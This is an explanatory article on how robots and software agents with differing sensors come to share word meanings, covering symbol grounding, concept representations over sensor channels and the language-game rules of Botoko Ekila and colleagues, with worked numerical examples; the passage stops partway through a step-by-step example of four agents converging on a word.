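# How agents with different sensors come to share word meanings

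## The problem of sharing words between agents that sense differently

Suppose two robots face a table that holds a red block, an orange block and a blue block. Robot A has a good camera, and robot B has an older one that makes every colour duller. Robot A says "red", and robot B has to point to the block robot A means. Both robots have the word, but neither can see through the other's camera. Robot B will succeed only if it has linked "red" to something in its own readings that picks out the same block.

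Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and language evolution study how physical or simulated robots that sense differently come to share words. In a typical experiment, a population of agents starts with no words and builds a vocabulary by referring to objects that its members can perceive. People are in a similar position. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* that people can observe each other's words but not their meanings, which stay within each speaker's body and mind.

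### The symbol grounding problem

Part of the difficulty already exists for a single agent. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) challenged the theory that the mind is a symbol system. Such a system combines arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. An outsider can interpret these tokens as being about horses or the weather, but Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself and not just to the outsider.

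Harnad compared the task to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to other entries, so the search never reaches a thing in the world. Someone who already speaks another language might succeed, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and a life's experience. He thought that learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic mind faces a similar task.

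Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition. A reader would hardly need a dictionary's definitions if every entry were already connected to the world in that way.

His own proposal builds up from the senses, starting with two abilities, discrimination and identification. Discriminating means judging whether two inputs are the same or how much they differ, and identifying means giving one name, such as "horse" or "donkey", to a whole class of inputs. Discrimination needs only an "iconic" representation, an analog copy of the sensory input. Because these copies blend into one another without a clear boundary between horses and donkeys, identification needs a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features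 that reliably distinguish members of a category from things that might be confused with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback about their names.

Names that rest on such representations can ground other names. Someone who can identify horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra on first sight. Harnad thought that names were a mere taxonomy, without meaning in the full sense, until they entered combinations like this one. Most of the agents in the experiments on shared vocabularies exchange single words, so by his standard they have reached only the bottom layer of language.

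### Grounding in a population

Harnad's sketch has one learner, who gets feedback based on an existing vocabulary. Two learners without such a vocabulary can each ground a word well and still misunderstand each other. If robot A's "red" excludes orange things and robot B's "red" includes them, each robot uses its word consistently, but robot B may still point to the wrong block when robot A asks for a red one.

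In *Social symbol grounding and language evolution*, Vogt and Divina (2007) define social symbol grounding as the task of grounding symbols across a population. They describe a symbol as a triangle of form (the signal), meaning (an internal representation that has some function for the agent) and referent (the thing in the world). For an agent on its own, the hard part is connecting meaning to referent, and any sound will do as the form. In a population, the form has to be a convention, so agents must also work out what others mean by it.

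Vogt and Divina argue that this probably makes the social problem the harder of the two, for a reason they take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In Quine's example, an anthropologist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could equally mean rabbit, dinner, running animal or undetached rabbit parts. Pointing at the rabbit narrows the options but doesn't show which one is right.

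Their simulation shows how much trouble this causes even when the agents' senses are alike. About 100 agents moved around a virtual world and talked about what they saw, with each word standing for one of 26 perceptual features, such as a colour or a shape. All the agents had the same ready-made categories and perceived without error. Accuracy, the share of exchanges in which the hearer arrived at exactly the meaning the speaker intended, rose to about 60% within 2,000 time steps and then stayed level. Guessing would have achieved at most 20%, but 60% is still far below reliable communication. The agents often stood where they could not see the same things, and different agents invented different words for the same feature. In earlier tests, in which the hearer received the speaker's exact meaning, accuracy reached 97%. Real agents cannot transmit meanings directly, and they face an additional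 problem if their sensors differ.

### Channels, concepts and contexts

In experiments on differing sensors, a feature channel is one continuous measurement that an agent takes of an object, such as its area or redness. A feature vector is the list of values that one agent perceives for one object, with one value per channel. One dataset that Botoko Ekila and colleagues use, made up of images of simple geometric objects, has 20 channels, including the number of corners, the width-to-height ratio and the position in the image. Suppose the robots at the table have a single channel, redness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robot A reads 0.9 for the red block, 0.7 for the orange one and 0.3 for the blue one. Robot B, whose camera is duller, reads 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1.

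A word form is the public label, the only part of a word that agents exchange. It can be any string, such as "demoxu", which agents invented in the experiments of Botoko Ekila and colleagues. The concept representation is the private structure over feature channels that an agent links to the word form. Robot A's concept for "red" might be just a typical redness of 0.9. One agent's concept for "demoxu" involved three channels, all related to size, and that agent used the word mostly for small spheres.

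The context is the set of objects in one interaction, and the topic is the object the speaker wants to pick out. A word is useful if it discriminates the topic, which here means that it singles the topic out from the rest of the context (Harnad uses the term differently). Botoko Ekila and colleagues measure this as discriminative power, which is how well the concept fits the topic minus how well it fits the closest other object.

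DP(c, T) = sim(c, T) − max sim(c, e), where *e* ranges over the other objects in the context.

If similarity is 1 minus the difference in redness, Robot A's "red" fits the red block at 1.0, the orange block at 0.8 and the blue block at 0.4, so its discriminative power for the red block is 0.2. Without the orange block, this rises to 0.6. If the table holds only the orange and blue blocks, "red" singles out the orange one with a discriminative power of 0.4. A word can therefore single out an object it describes badly, provided it describes the alternatives worse.

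### Sending readings, copying concepts

Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls (2019) argue in *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* that robots in the real world cannot replace words with raw sensor values, because two robots never record quite the same ones. If robot A sent the number it read for an object, robot B could not reliably find the object by looking for that number. The robots view the scene from different positions, the light changes, and their bodies may differ. In the paper's example, two Nao robots (small humanoids) look at the same green toy monster, and one records its colour as (7, 246, 9) while the other records (5, 243, 2).

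That example is weak on its own, because a robot that looked for the closest match instead of an exact one would easily find the green monster, as long as no other monster was nearly the same green. The argument needs a larger gap, such as the one between robots A and B. If robot A sends 0.7 to ask for the orange block, robot B finds the red one, because that block reads exactly 0.7 on its sensor.

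Copying the concept instead of the reading causes the same problem, because robot A's typical value for "orange" is also 0.7, which means red on robot B's scale. Using real cameras, Kira (2009) found in *Mapping Grounded Object Properties across Perceptually Heterogeneous Embodiments* that copied colour concepts did little better than guessing.

An engineer could calibrate both cameras against a common standard. This is sensible for a fleet of identical robots from one workshop, and copying would then be the quickest way to spread a concept. Nevens and colleagues object that calibration introduces central control, which conflicts with the idea of autonomous agents. A more basic limit is that calibration can only align channels that both agents have. If robot B had no colour camera, its feature vector would have no place for robot A's 0.7.

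For these reasons, much of the work in this field lets agents exchange very little. In *Emergence of Linguistic Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems Through Situated Communicative Interactions*, Botoko Ekila (2024) states the rule that agents share word forms but not meanings. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) apply the same restriction to neural networks. The agents exchange symbols and learn whether the exchange succeeded, but they cannot inspect each other's internal representations. When an exchange fails, the listener learns which object was the topic, as if someone had pointed to it, and then takes its own sensor reading of that object.

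### How perception can differ

Robot B's camera always reads 0.2 lower than robot A's. This kind of fixed offset is called a calibration shift. Botoko Ekila and colleagues simulate it by drawing one offset for each sensor of each agent at the start of a run and keeping it constant. An agent that learns its own concepts from its own readings doesn't need to detect the offset. Robot B learns to associate "orange" with 0.5.

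Sensor noise is a random error, which the same simulations generate separately for each sensor in every interaction. An agent cannot settle on one right value for an object, because a sensor might read the orange block as 0.5 now and 0.65 a moment later. The agent can learn roughly how widely the readings scatter, but when the scatter is wider than the gap between two objects' values, it will sometimes confuse them.

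Botoko Ekila and colleagues give each agent a random selection from the 20 channels, so the agents do not all have the same measurements. They call this mixed-sensor population heteromorphic. What an agent loses depends on the objects. If the red and orange blocks differ only in colour, an agent without colour channels cannot learn to tell them apart. If the orange block is also larger, the agent can attach "orange" to size and often use the word successfully.

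The gap is widest between agents with different senses, such as one that sees objects and one that hears them when someone taps them. They share no sensory channel, and Kira expects meaningful communication between them to be much harder. Agents that receive identical input can also represent it differently. Many recent agents use an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or sound into a feature vector. In the model of Toquebiau and colleagues, each agent trains its own encoder, so the fifth number in one agent's vector need not correspond to the fifth number in another's.

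### Three senses of "compatible"

Botoko Ekila and colleagues describe their agents' vocabularies as individually built yet "compatible on a communicative level". This compatibility concerns what agents achieve with a word. Whether they would choose the same word, and whether their private representations have a similar structure, are separate questions with their own measures.

Communicative success is the share of interactions in which the listener identifies the topic. Botoko Ekila and colleagues count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and average over the last 1,000 interactions. The number of objects in the context affects how to interpret the result, because a blind guess succeeds a third of the time with three objects and a tenth of the time with ten. Success is also a weaker requirement than the accuracy that Vogt and Divina measured. If the speaker means "red", the listener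 takes the word to mean "square", and the only red object is also the only square one, the interaction succeeds but accuracy is zero. Researchers disagree about how much success reveals about concepts, partly because *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) found that neural agents succeeded even when random noise replaced the pictures.

Linguistic coherence is the share of interactions in which the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker, had their roles been reversed. Agents can succeed without it. If robot A prefers "red" and robot B prefers "crimson", but each can interpret the other's word, they will succeed every time with a coherence of zero. Coherence without success cannot happen under the rules of Botoko Ekila and colleagues, because an agent chooses an existing word only if its own concept for that word fits the topic better than it fits anything else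 in the context. A listener that would have chosen the speaker's word therefore also points to the right object on hearing it. Toquebiau and colleagues extend the measure to a whole population by computing the probability that two agents utter the same symbol for the same scene. If eight agents out of ten say "demoxu" and the other two say "fusemo", 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 64%.

The structure of private representations is harder to compare, since the channels may not correspond. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids the need to match channels by checking whether two systems represent the same pairs of objects as similar. Each system has a square table with a row and a column for every object, in which each cell holds the dissimilarity between two objects (Nili et al., 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). One then correlates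 the two tables. A direct comparison would first require a mapping from the parts of one system to the parts of the other, which can be difficult to establish (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*).

Three blocks give only three pairs to compare. Another robot, C, has no camera and weighs the blocks instead. The red one weighs 200 g, the orange one 500 g and the blue one 250 g. The differences between the blocks are as follows.

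| | Red–orange | Red–blue | Orange–blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A (redness) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Robot B (redness, dull camera) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Robot C (weight in grams) | 300 | 50 | 250 |

Robots A and B put the pairs in the same order, so the correlation between their ranks is 1, the highest possible. This holds even though robot B would mistake robot A's orange for red if it received the raw number. Robot C has the order exactly reversed, and its rank correlation with robot A is −1. (Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis, which would use many objects.)

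Yet robots A and C can still communicate if robot C ties "red" to 200 g, "orange" to 500 g and "blue" to 250 g. As long as these three blocks stay on the table, success and coherence are both 100%. But if the red block is replaced with another red one that weighs 260 g, robot C will point to the blue block when robot A says "red", because 250 g is now the closest weight to 200 g.

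## How a concept is represented over sensor readings

Robot C failed because it had reduced "red" to a single number, which is about the simplest concept an agent can have. Richer designs also record how far a concept extends, or which sensor channels matter to it.

### A single typical point

A prototype is the typical value around which an agent organises a concept, or the typical point if the agent has several channels. The idea comes from psychology. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, and Gärdenfors and Williams (2001), in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, take such findings as evidence that people classify things by their resemblance to a typical member.

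An agent can interpret a word by picking the object closest to that word's prototype. It can name an object by picking the word whose prototype is closest to the object, a rule known as nearest-prototype classification. Under this rule, robot C would call the new red block "blue".

This rule divides all possible readings into cells, one for each word (a Voronoi tessellation). It needs very little memory, because the agent stores one point per word and can work out the borders when needed. It also gives a name to every object, even one unlike any the agent has encountered, so Robot C would call a 5 kg block "orange".

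If each prototype is a single point, the border between two words always falls halfway between their prototypes, even if one word covers a wide range and the other a narrow one. Gärdenfors and Williams deal with this by giving each prototype a radius. Suppose two prototypes lie at 0 and 10 on one channel. Without radii, the border is at 5. If the first prototype has a radius of 6 and the second has none, and the agent compares the squared distance minus the squared radius for each prototype, the border moves to 6.8.

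The channels also need a common scale. If robot C gained a camera, differences in redness would be at most 1, while differences in weight would run to hundreds of grams, so colour would hardly affect the distance. Rescaling helps, but no single scale suits every word, because "heavy" should depend only on weight and "red" only on redness.

### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors set out his theory of conceptual spaces in a book in 2000. In this theory, every object is a point in a space whose axes are qualities such as hue, temperature or weight, and a concept is a region of that space. The closer two objects lie, the more alike they are. Axes that people cannot perceive separately, such as the pitch and loudness of a sound, form a domain.

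Gärdenfors proposes that a natural property, such as "red", occupies a convex region of one domain. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. Someone who calls two shades red should therefore also call the shades between them red. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a way to measure how close a set of shades is to being convex, by dividing the set's size by the size of the smallest convex region that contains it. A convex set scores 1, and a set that fills half of that region scores 0.5.

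Regions can represent words that have no typical value. In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, a reply to a critic, Gärdenfors argues that length, weight and age have no prototypes, although "long" and "heavy" still cover convex ranges. For example, "heavy" might mean everything above 20 kg, and no weight in that range has to be typical.

The drawback is that an agent has to learn where a region ends, which is difficult with noisy sensors. *From Continuous Observations to Symbolic Concepts* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020) discusses an older technique, version space learning, which narrows a concept down between the most general and the most specific descriptions that fit the examples. One mislabelled example can put a boundary in the wrong place, and the learner often struggles to recover.

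Assigning each reading to its nearest prototype divides the space into cells, and whether those cells are convex depends on how the agent measures distance. With straight-line distance, the border between two prototypes is straight and every cell is convex. With Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on each channel, the border can bend, so a cell may not be convex. For example, if the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (2, 1), the points (1.4, 0) and (0.4, 2) are both closer to the first, but the point midway between them, (0.9, 1), is 1.9 from the first and only 1.1 from the second. Gärdenfors and Williams point out that such cells still have the weaker property of being star-shaped, which means that every point between the prototype and a member of the cell also belongs to the cell.

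For a concept that spans several domains, such as "apple", the theory of conceptual spaces combines the domains by Manhattan distance. Bechberger and Kühnberger show in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) that under this distance a convex region has to be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. A box like this cannot express a correlation, such as the one between age and height in their example concept, "child". If the box runs from 2 to 12 years and from 85 to 150 cm, it includes a two-year-old who is 150 cm tall. In *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017), they instead build concepts from several overlapping boxes. The resulting concepts are star-shaped and can represent height rising with age.

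Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, goes further and recommends a weaker requirement in general. Among other objections, he argues that convex properties can combine into non-convex concepts, and that swans are black or white but not the shades between. Gärdenfors replies that convexity is a prediction that experiments could refute, so showing that it might fail does not count against it. He adds that colour does not help to define swans, and that people would still call a yellow bird a swan if it were otherwise like one. That is plausible for swans, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because few concepts will count as exceptions if a theorist may drop any domain in which a concept's members form separate patches.

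The theory also depends on having the right axes. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026) lists finding them among the theory's practical difficulties. Most researchers in cognitive science have derived them from people's similarity judgments, according to *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025). A robot's feature channels already give it axes, but human concepts need not be convex on them. Hue is a circle, and a sensor that reports it as a number from 0 to 255 cuts the circle at red, so reds appear at both ends of the scale. An agent that averages two red readings of 5 and 250 gets 127.5, which is cyan.

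### Words as weighted features

Quine's "gavagai" problem gets harder when objects have more properties that a word could refer to. Wellens, Loetzsch and Steels (2008) calculated in *Flexible Word Meaning in Embodied Agents* that if an object has 60 features and a word can mean any combination of them, there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible meanings. Earlier programs kept a list of candidate meanings and eliminated them one by one, which is infeasible with this many.

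Wellens and colleagues instead had each agent store one meaning per word, made up of a set of features, each with a certainty score. Two of Sony's humanoid QRIO robots looked at coloured toys and geometric objects and measured ten channels, including position, size, brightness and colour. The software scaled each channel from 0 to 1 and divided it into four intervals. For example, an object with a green–red value of 0.88 received the feature "green-red-4".

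An agent compares a word with an object by adding up the certainty scores of the features they share, separately for the word and the object, and multiplying the two sums. It does the same for the features they do not share, subtracts the second product from the first, and divides the difference by the product of the total scores. The resulting similarity ranges from −1 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same features). For example, if a word has one feature with a score of 0.9, and the object has this feature with a score of 1 and two others with scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the similarity is (0.9 × 1 − 0 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 1.3), or 0.77. After each game, both agents raise the scores of the word's features that matched the topic, lower the others, and delete any that fall to zero. If the game failed, the listener also adds the topic's features that the word lacked, with low scores.

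The researchers recorded both robots' views of 150 scenes and let 25 software agents use the recordings. Communicative success passed 80% by about 10,000 games and reached 95% after 50,000, with 25 to 30 words per agent. The agents' private meanings still differed widely. After 10,000 games, one agent had three features for the word "nuside" and another had nine, though all four agents that the paper compares included the same yellowish feature.

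The meanings of individual words changed a good deal. One began as roughly "thin" and became "thin, low, bright and red", while another went from "orange, small and bright" to just "orange". Words ended up with about one feature each in a simulated world where features occurred together at random, and an average of 2.75 where features tended to occur together.

The agents also learned which channels to rely on. The two robots stood in different places, and their readings of the same object differed by an average of 0.02 on the green–red channel but by 0.15 on one of the position channels. The agents had no access to these figures, yet the colour and brightness channels ended up with the highest scores and the position channels with some of the lowest. However, the 25 agents shared only two sets of recordings, so the result covers only one pair of viewpoints.

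Dividing sensor channels into intervals loses information. If the cuts fall at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a robot that reads 0.49 and another that reads 0.51 record different features, while readings of 0.26 and 0.49 count as the same feature. Spranger and Beuls surveyed word learning over continuous values in *Referential Uncertainty and Word Learning in High-dimensional, Continuous Meaning Spaces* (2016) and found few models that dealt with the problem.

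### A distribution on every channel

Nevens and colleagues kept the weights from Wellens's later doctoral thesis but replaced the intervals with continuous values. For every channel, their concept has a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation, and a weight for how much the channel matters. Botoko Ekila and colleagues use the same structure and compute the similarity between a concept *c* and an object's feature vector *x* as follows.

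sim(c, x) = Σᵢ (ωᵢ / Σₖ ωₖ) × exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ)

The sum runs over the agent's channels, and each channel *i* contributes a share of the total.

- ωᵢ is the channel's weight, between 0 and 1. Dividing it by the sum of all the weights turns it into a share, so that a concept does not score higher just because it has more relevant channels.
- xᵢ is the value that this agent perceives for the object, and μᵢ is the concept's mean, or typical value.
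- σᵢ is the concept's standard deviation. Dividing by it expresses the distance from the mean in deviations, so a gap of 0.1 is large for a narrow concept and small for a broad one.
- exp(−|…|) turns this distance into a closeness, which is 1 at the mean, 0.37 at one deviation, 0.14 at two and 0.05 at three.

Suppose an agent has a word for small things. On the size channel, the word has a weight of 0.9, a mean of 0.20 and a deviation of 0.05. On the hue channel, it has a weight of 0.1, a mean of 0.60 and a deviation of 0.10. Object A has size 0.25 and hue 0.40, and object B has size 0.35 and hue 0.60.

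| Channel | A's distance (deviations) | A's score | B's distance (deviations) | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.050 = 0.045 |
| Hue | 2 | 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.014 | 0 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 |
| Total | | 0.345 | | 0.145 |

The word fits A better, and its discriminative power for A is 0.345 − 0.145, or about 0.20. B matches the typical hue perfectly, but hue has little weight. If both weights were 0.5, A would score 0.25 and B 0.52, so the word would pick out B.

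In the earlier formula used by Nevens and colleagues, closeness falls in a straight line from 1 at the mean to 0 at two deviations and −1 at four, where it levels off. A badly mismatched channel could therefore cancel out a good match elsewhere. In the newer formula, closeness never drops below zero, so a very wrong reading on one channel lowers the overall match by at most that channel's share of the weight. This should help an agent with a faulty sensor.

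The same leniency makes it hard to require that an object meet two conditions at once. Suppose size and hue have equal weight. An object with a perfect size and a hue five deviations from the mean scores 0.50. An object two deviations from the mean in both size and hue scores only 0.14, although many people would call it the better example. The formula also breaks Gärdenfors's convexity rule. An object midway between one with a perfect size and a terrible hue and one with the reverse is mediocre on both, and it scores lower than either. The objects above a given score form a star-shaped region around the mean, sometimes with long arms along the axes.

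This representation has two limits, however the scores are combined. Because each channel has its own distribution, it cannot record correlations between channels, such as that between a child's age and height. A mean also represents open-ended words poorly. In Nevens and colleagues' images, for example, "left" covers horizontal positions from 0 to 240. Most objects on the left have positions around 170, so an object at position 20 counts as a poorer example than one at 170, although it is further left. Statistical tests showed that none of their channels was normally distributed, although most values came close to a normal distribution.

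### How a concept specialises

When an agent first acquires a word, it has seen only one example. In the method of Botoko Ekila and colleagues, the agent stores its own reading of the topic on each channel as that channel's mean, and gives every channel a deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 0.5. At this point, the word might be about any of the channels.

With each new example, the agent updates the means and deviations using Welford's algorithm (1962), which doesn't require storing past readings. For each channel, the agent keeps only the number of examples *N*, the mean μ, and *M*, a running total of squared differences from the mean. When a new reading *x* arrives, the agent updates these values as follows.

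1. It adds 1 to *N*.
2. It computes the difference between *x* and the old mean, and moves the mean by this difference divided by *N*.
3. It multiplies the difference from the old mean by the difference from the new mean, and adds the product to *M*.
4. It takes the square root of *M*/*N* as the new deviation.

For example, suppose the first reading is 0.20 and the deviation is 0.01, so that *M* is 0.0001. A second reading of 0.26 moves the mean to 0.23 and raises *M* by 0.06 × 0.03 to 0.0019, which gives a deviation of 0.031. A third reading of 0.20 moves the mean to 0.22 and the deviation to 0.029. Later readings move the mean less because the agent divides by a growing *N*. In Nevens and colleagues' model, the agent updates every channel this way, even those with a low weight, in case a channel becomes important when the surroundings change.

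The weights depend on the other objects in the context. The agent first finds every channel that singles out the topic by itself. From all the combinations that include these channels, it then picks the one with the highest discriminative power. It tries combinations because two channels can single out the topic together even when neither does alone. For example, it takes both size and colour to distinguish a small red block from a small blue one and a large red one. Starting from the channels that work alone keeps the search manageable, since 20 channels have over a million combinations.

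The agent then raises the weights of the channels in the winning combination and lowers all the others. Each weight is an S-shaped function of the channel's position *s*, 1 / (1 + e^(−s/2)). The agent adds 1 to *s* for each channel in the winning combination and subtracts 5 for every other channel. From a starting weight of 0.5, a single increase brings the weight to 0.62 and a single decrease brings it to 0.08. A channel therefore has to be in the winning combination in more than five games out of six to gain weight in the long run. The curve is almost flat near 0 and 1, so weights close to either value change little from one game to the next.

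In the example with objects A and B, size singles out A but hue does not. The discriminative power is 0.32 with size alone, higher than the 0.20 with both channels, so the agent raises the weight of size from 0.9 to 0.94 and lowers that of hue from 0.1 to 0.01. If the means and deviations stayed the same, the word's discriminative power for A would rise to 0.31.

After many games, some concepts depend on a single channel. When Botoko Ekila and colleagues gave their agents data on wines, one agent's word "zapose" had weight only on residual sugar, with a mean of 12.34 grams per litre and a deviation of 1.39. A person can read this as "medium sweet". Another agent learned from credit card transactions described by abstract statistical components, and its word "bogezi" covers a narrow range of the second component. This word is just as precise, but a person can't interpret it because the component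 has no meaning to them.

### Learning human words from a tutor

Nevens and colleagues tested their version of the method with one tutor, which always spoke, and one learner, which always listened. The scenes came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images that each show 3 to 10 simple objects. The tutor had no sensors and read a list of each object's properties, such as "green, cube, large, rubber". The learner had only continuous channels and started with no words. It had to learn 19 concepts that the tutor already had: three shapes, eight colours, two sizes, two materials and four positions.

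In each game, the tutor chose one object in the scene as the topic and a word that applied to no other object there. If no single word distinguished the topic, the tutor chose another topic or scene. The learner pointed to the object that best matched its concept for that word, and the tutor then showed it the correct object. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with 10,000 games per run, and measured success while the learner was still learning.

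The learner received two kinds of input. In the simulated version, the property lists were converted into numbers with random variation small enough that different colours or sizes never overlapped. Success reached 100% after about 500 games. In the more realistic version, a neural network found the objects in the images and other software measured them, so shadows and overlapping objects affected the readings. Success levelled off at 91%, also after about 500 games. The learner acquired all 19 concepts in both versions, and the concepts mostly used sensible channels. For example, "sphere" in the realistic version depended on the ratio of width to height, how closely the outline matched a circle, and how much of its bounding box the object filled.

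The learner could have succeeded by relying on coincidences, such as treating shape as part of "blue" if all the blue objects it saw were cubes or spheres. To check, the researchers trained it on scenes in which cubes were only grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan. They then stopped the learning and swapped the two sets of colours. With 500 training games, success was the same after the swap in the simulated version and slightly lower in the realistic one. Some colour concepts did include the ratio of width to height, but with a very low weight.

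The learner also adapted when new concepts were introduced in stages. The first scenes contained only large rubber cubes in four colours, and later ones added small objects, other shapes, metal and four more colours, with fewer images each time. Success dipped at each change and then recovered quickly, though the dips were larger with realistic input.

In a harder test, the tutor could use up to four words, so it no longer had to avoid difficult topics. It needed one word for 63% of the objects, two for 36% and three for 1%. The learner interpreted a phrase by merging the concepts of its words. If a channel appeared in several concepts, the learner kept the version with the highest weight. Success fell to 97% with simulated input and to 83% with realistic input.

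These results show that weighted distributions can capture most of a basic human vocabulary from a few hundred examples, even when the tutor and the learner have completely different access to the objects. However, all 19 distinctions came from the people who designed the scenes, and the tutor supplied the words. The agents of Botoko Ekila and colleagues saw the same kind of scenes without a tutor, and their words did not always match human ones. One agent used "demoxu" for small spheres 73% of the time, whereas the tutor would have needed two words to describe a small sphere.

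## How a population agrees on words by playing language games

The agents that invented "demoxu" had no tutor and started without any words. They built their vocabulary by playing language games, in which a speaker uses a word to direct a listener to an object and both learn from the outcome. The computer scientist Luc Steels and others have used such games since the 1990s to study how languages might begin. In the usual form, as Nevens and colleagues describe it, two members of a population play each game without central control, and neither can read the other's mind.

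In earlier versions of the game, Wellens's agents invented their own words but used discrete features, and the learner with a tutor handled continuous readings but could only acquire words the tutor already had. In many neural experiments, an agent can speak or listen but not both. Botoko Ekila and colleagues designed a method that has none of these restrictions and works on any dataset that describes objects by continuous measurements.

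### The steps of one game

For each word it acquires, an agent stores a word form, a concept representation (a mean, a deviation and a weight for every channel) and an entrenchment score. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how well the word has worked for that agent in past games. Only the form is public, so two agents can give the same word different scores.

A game has seven steps.

1. The program draws a context of 3 to 10 objects at random.
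2. It draws two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the listener. Each perceives the objects through its own sensors.
3. It picks one of the objects at random as the topic and reveals the choice only to the speaker.
4. The speaker collects its candidate words, which are those whose concepts fit the topic better than any other object in the context. It multiplies each candidate's entrenchment score by its discriminative power and utters the word with the highest product. If it has no candidates, it invents a word by taking a random string and building a concept from its own reading of the topic.
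5. If the listener knows the word, it points to the object that best fits its own concept. Otherwise, it signals that it did not understand.
6. The speaker signals success or failure. After a failure, it points to the topic.
7. Both agents update their vocabularies.

The product in step 4 balances a word's past success against how well it works in the present context. Suppose a speaker wants to refer to a red block that is next to an orange one and is the only square block. The speaker's word "red" has a score of 0.9 but a discriminative power of only 0.2, because "red" also fits the orange block fairly well. Its word "square" has a score of 0.5 and a discriminative power of 0.6. The products are 0.18 and 0.30, so the speaker says "square". Without the orange block, the discriminative power of "red" rises to 0.6 and its product to 0.54, so the speaker says "red".

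The updates in step 7 depend on how the game ended.

| Outcome | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| The listener points to the topic | Adds 0.1 to the word's score, lowers rival words slightly, updates the concept | Does the same |
| The listener points to another object | Subtracts 0.1 from the word's score | Subtracts 0.1 from the word's score, updates the concept |
| The listener does not know the word | Subtracts 0.1 from the word's score | Adopts the word with a score of 0.5 and builds a concept from its own reading of the topic |

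An invented word also starts at 0.5, and scores stay between 0 and 1. The researchers tuned these default settings beforehand. The default population has 10 agents.

After a failed game, only the listener changes its concept, so the speaker's usage serves as the standard. No agent has lasting authority, because the program assigns the roles anew in every game.

### How much a rival word loses

After a success, both agents lower the scores of all their other candidate words for the topic. Some of these words mean nearly the same as the one that succeeded, while others have different meanings that also fit the topic. For example, "small" and "blue" both single out a small blue ball among large red ones. If every success with "small" lowered the score of "blue" as much as that of "little", agents would keep weakening words they need for other objects.

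The penalty is therefore 0.02 times the similarity between the two concepts. The similarity between concepts *q* and *r* is the following sum over all channels.

sim(q, r) = Σᵢ (1 − Hᵢ) × (1 − |vᵢ(q) − vᵢ(r)|) × (vᵢ(q) + vᵢ(r)) / 2

- Hᵢ is the Hellinger distance between the two concepts' normal distributions on channel *i*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and approaches 1 as they stop overlapping.
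- vᵢ is the channel's weight as a share of the concept's total weight. The middle factor shrinks when one concept relies on the channel much more than the other does.
- The last factor is the average of the two shares, so channels that matter to the concepts count for more.

For normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the Hellinger distance has an exact formula.

H = √(1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))))

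Suppose an agent's word "small" has 90% of its weight on size and 10% on hue, and its word "little" has 80% on size and 20% on hue. On the size channel, the words have means of 0.20 and 0.25 and deviations of 0.05. The Hellinger distance between them is 0.34, so the channel contributes 0.66 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.50. On the hue channel, they have means of 0.60 and 0.30 and deviations of 0.10, and the channel contributes 0.02. The similarity is therefore about 0.53, and each success with "small" lowers the score of "little" by about 0.011.

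A third word, "green", has the same means and deviations as "small" but puts 10% of its weight on size and 90% on hue. The similarity between the two words is therefore only 0.2, and the penalty is 0.004. Two words that put all their weight on different channels have a similarity of zero, so neither is penalized because of the other.

Every new concept starts with a deviation of just 0.01, so if an agent forms two concepts from readings that differ by 0.05 on some channel, that channel adds almost nothing to their similarity under the formula. The agent will hardly treat the two words as competing until further examples have widened the concepts' distributions.

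### From one invention to a shared word

In this example, four agents with noise-free sensors start with no words and keep talking about the same red block in front of the same other objects. The words "pamilo" and "tirudo" are made up, but the scores follow the default rules.

In game 1, agent 1 speaks to agent 2 about a block. Agent 1 has no words, so it invents "pamilo" with a score of 0.5. Agent 2 doesn't know the word and adopts it, and agent 1 lowers its own score for it to 0.4. In game 2, agent 3 speaks to agent 4 and invents "tirudo" for the same block. Agent 4 adopts the word and agent 3 lowers its own score for it to 0.4, so the population now has two words for the block.

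In game 3, agent 1 says "pamilo" to agent 4, which adopts it. Agent 4 now has both "tirudo" and "pamilo", each with a score of 0.5. In game 4, agent 2 says "pamilo" to agent 4, which points to the red block. Both agents raise their score for "pamilo" to 0.6. Agent 4 built its two concepts from the same readings, so their similarity is 1, and its score for "tirudo" drops by the full 0.02. In game 5, agent 4 says "pamilo" to agent 3, which doesn't know the word and adopts it.

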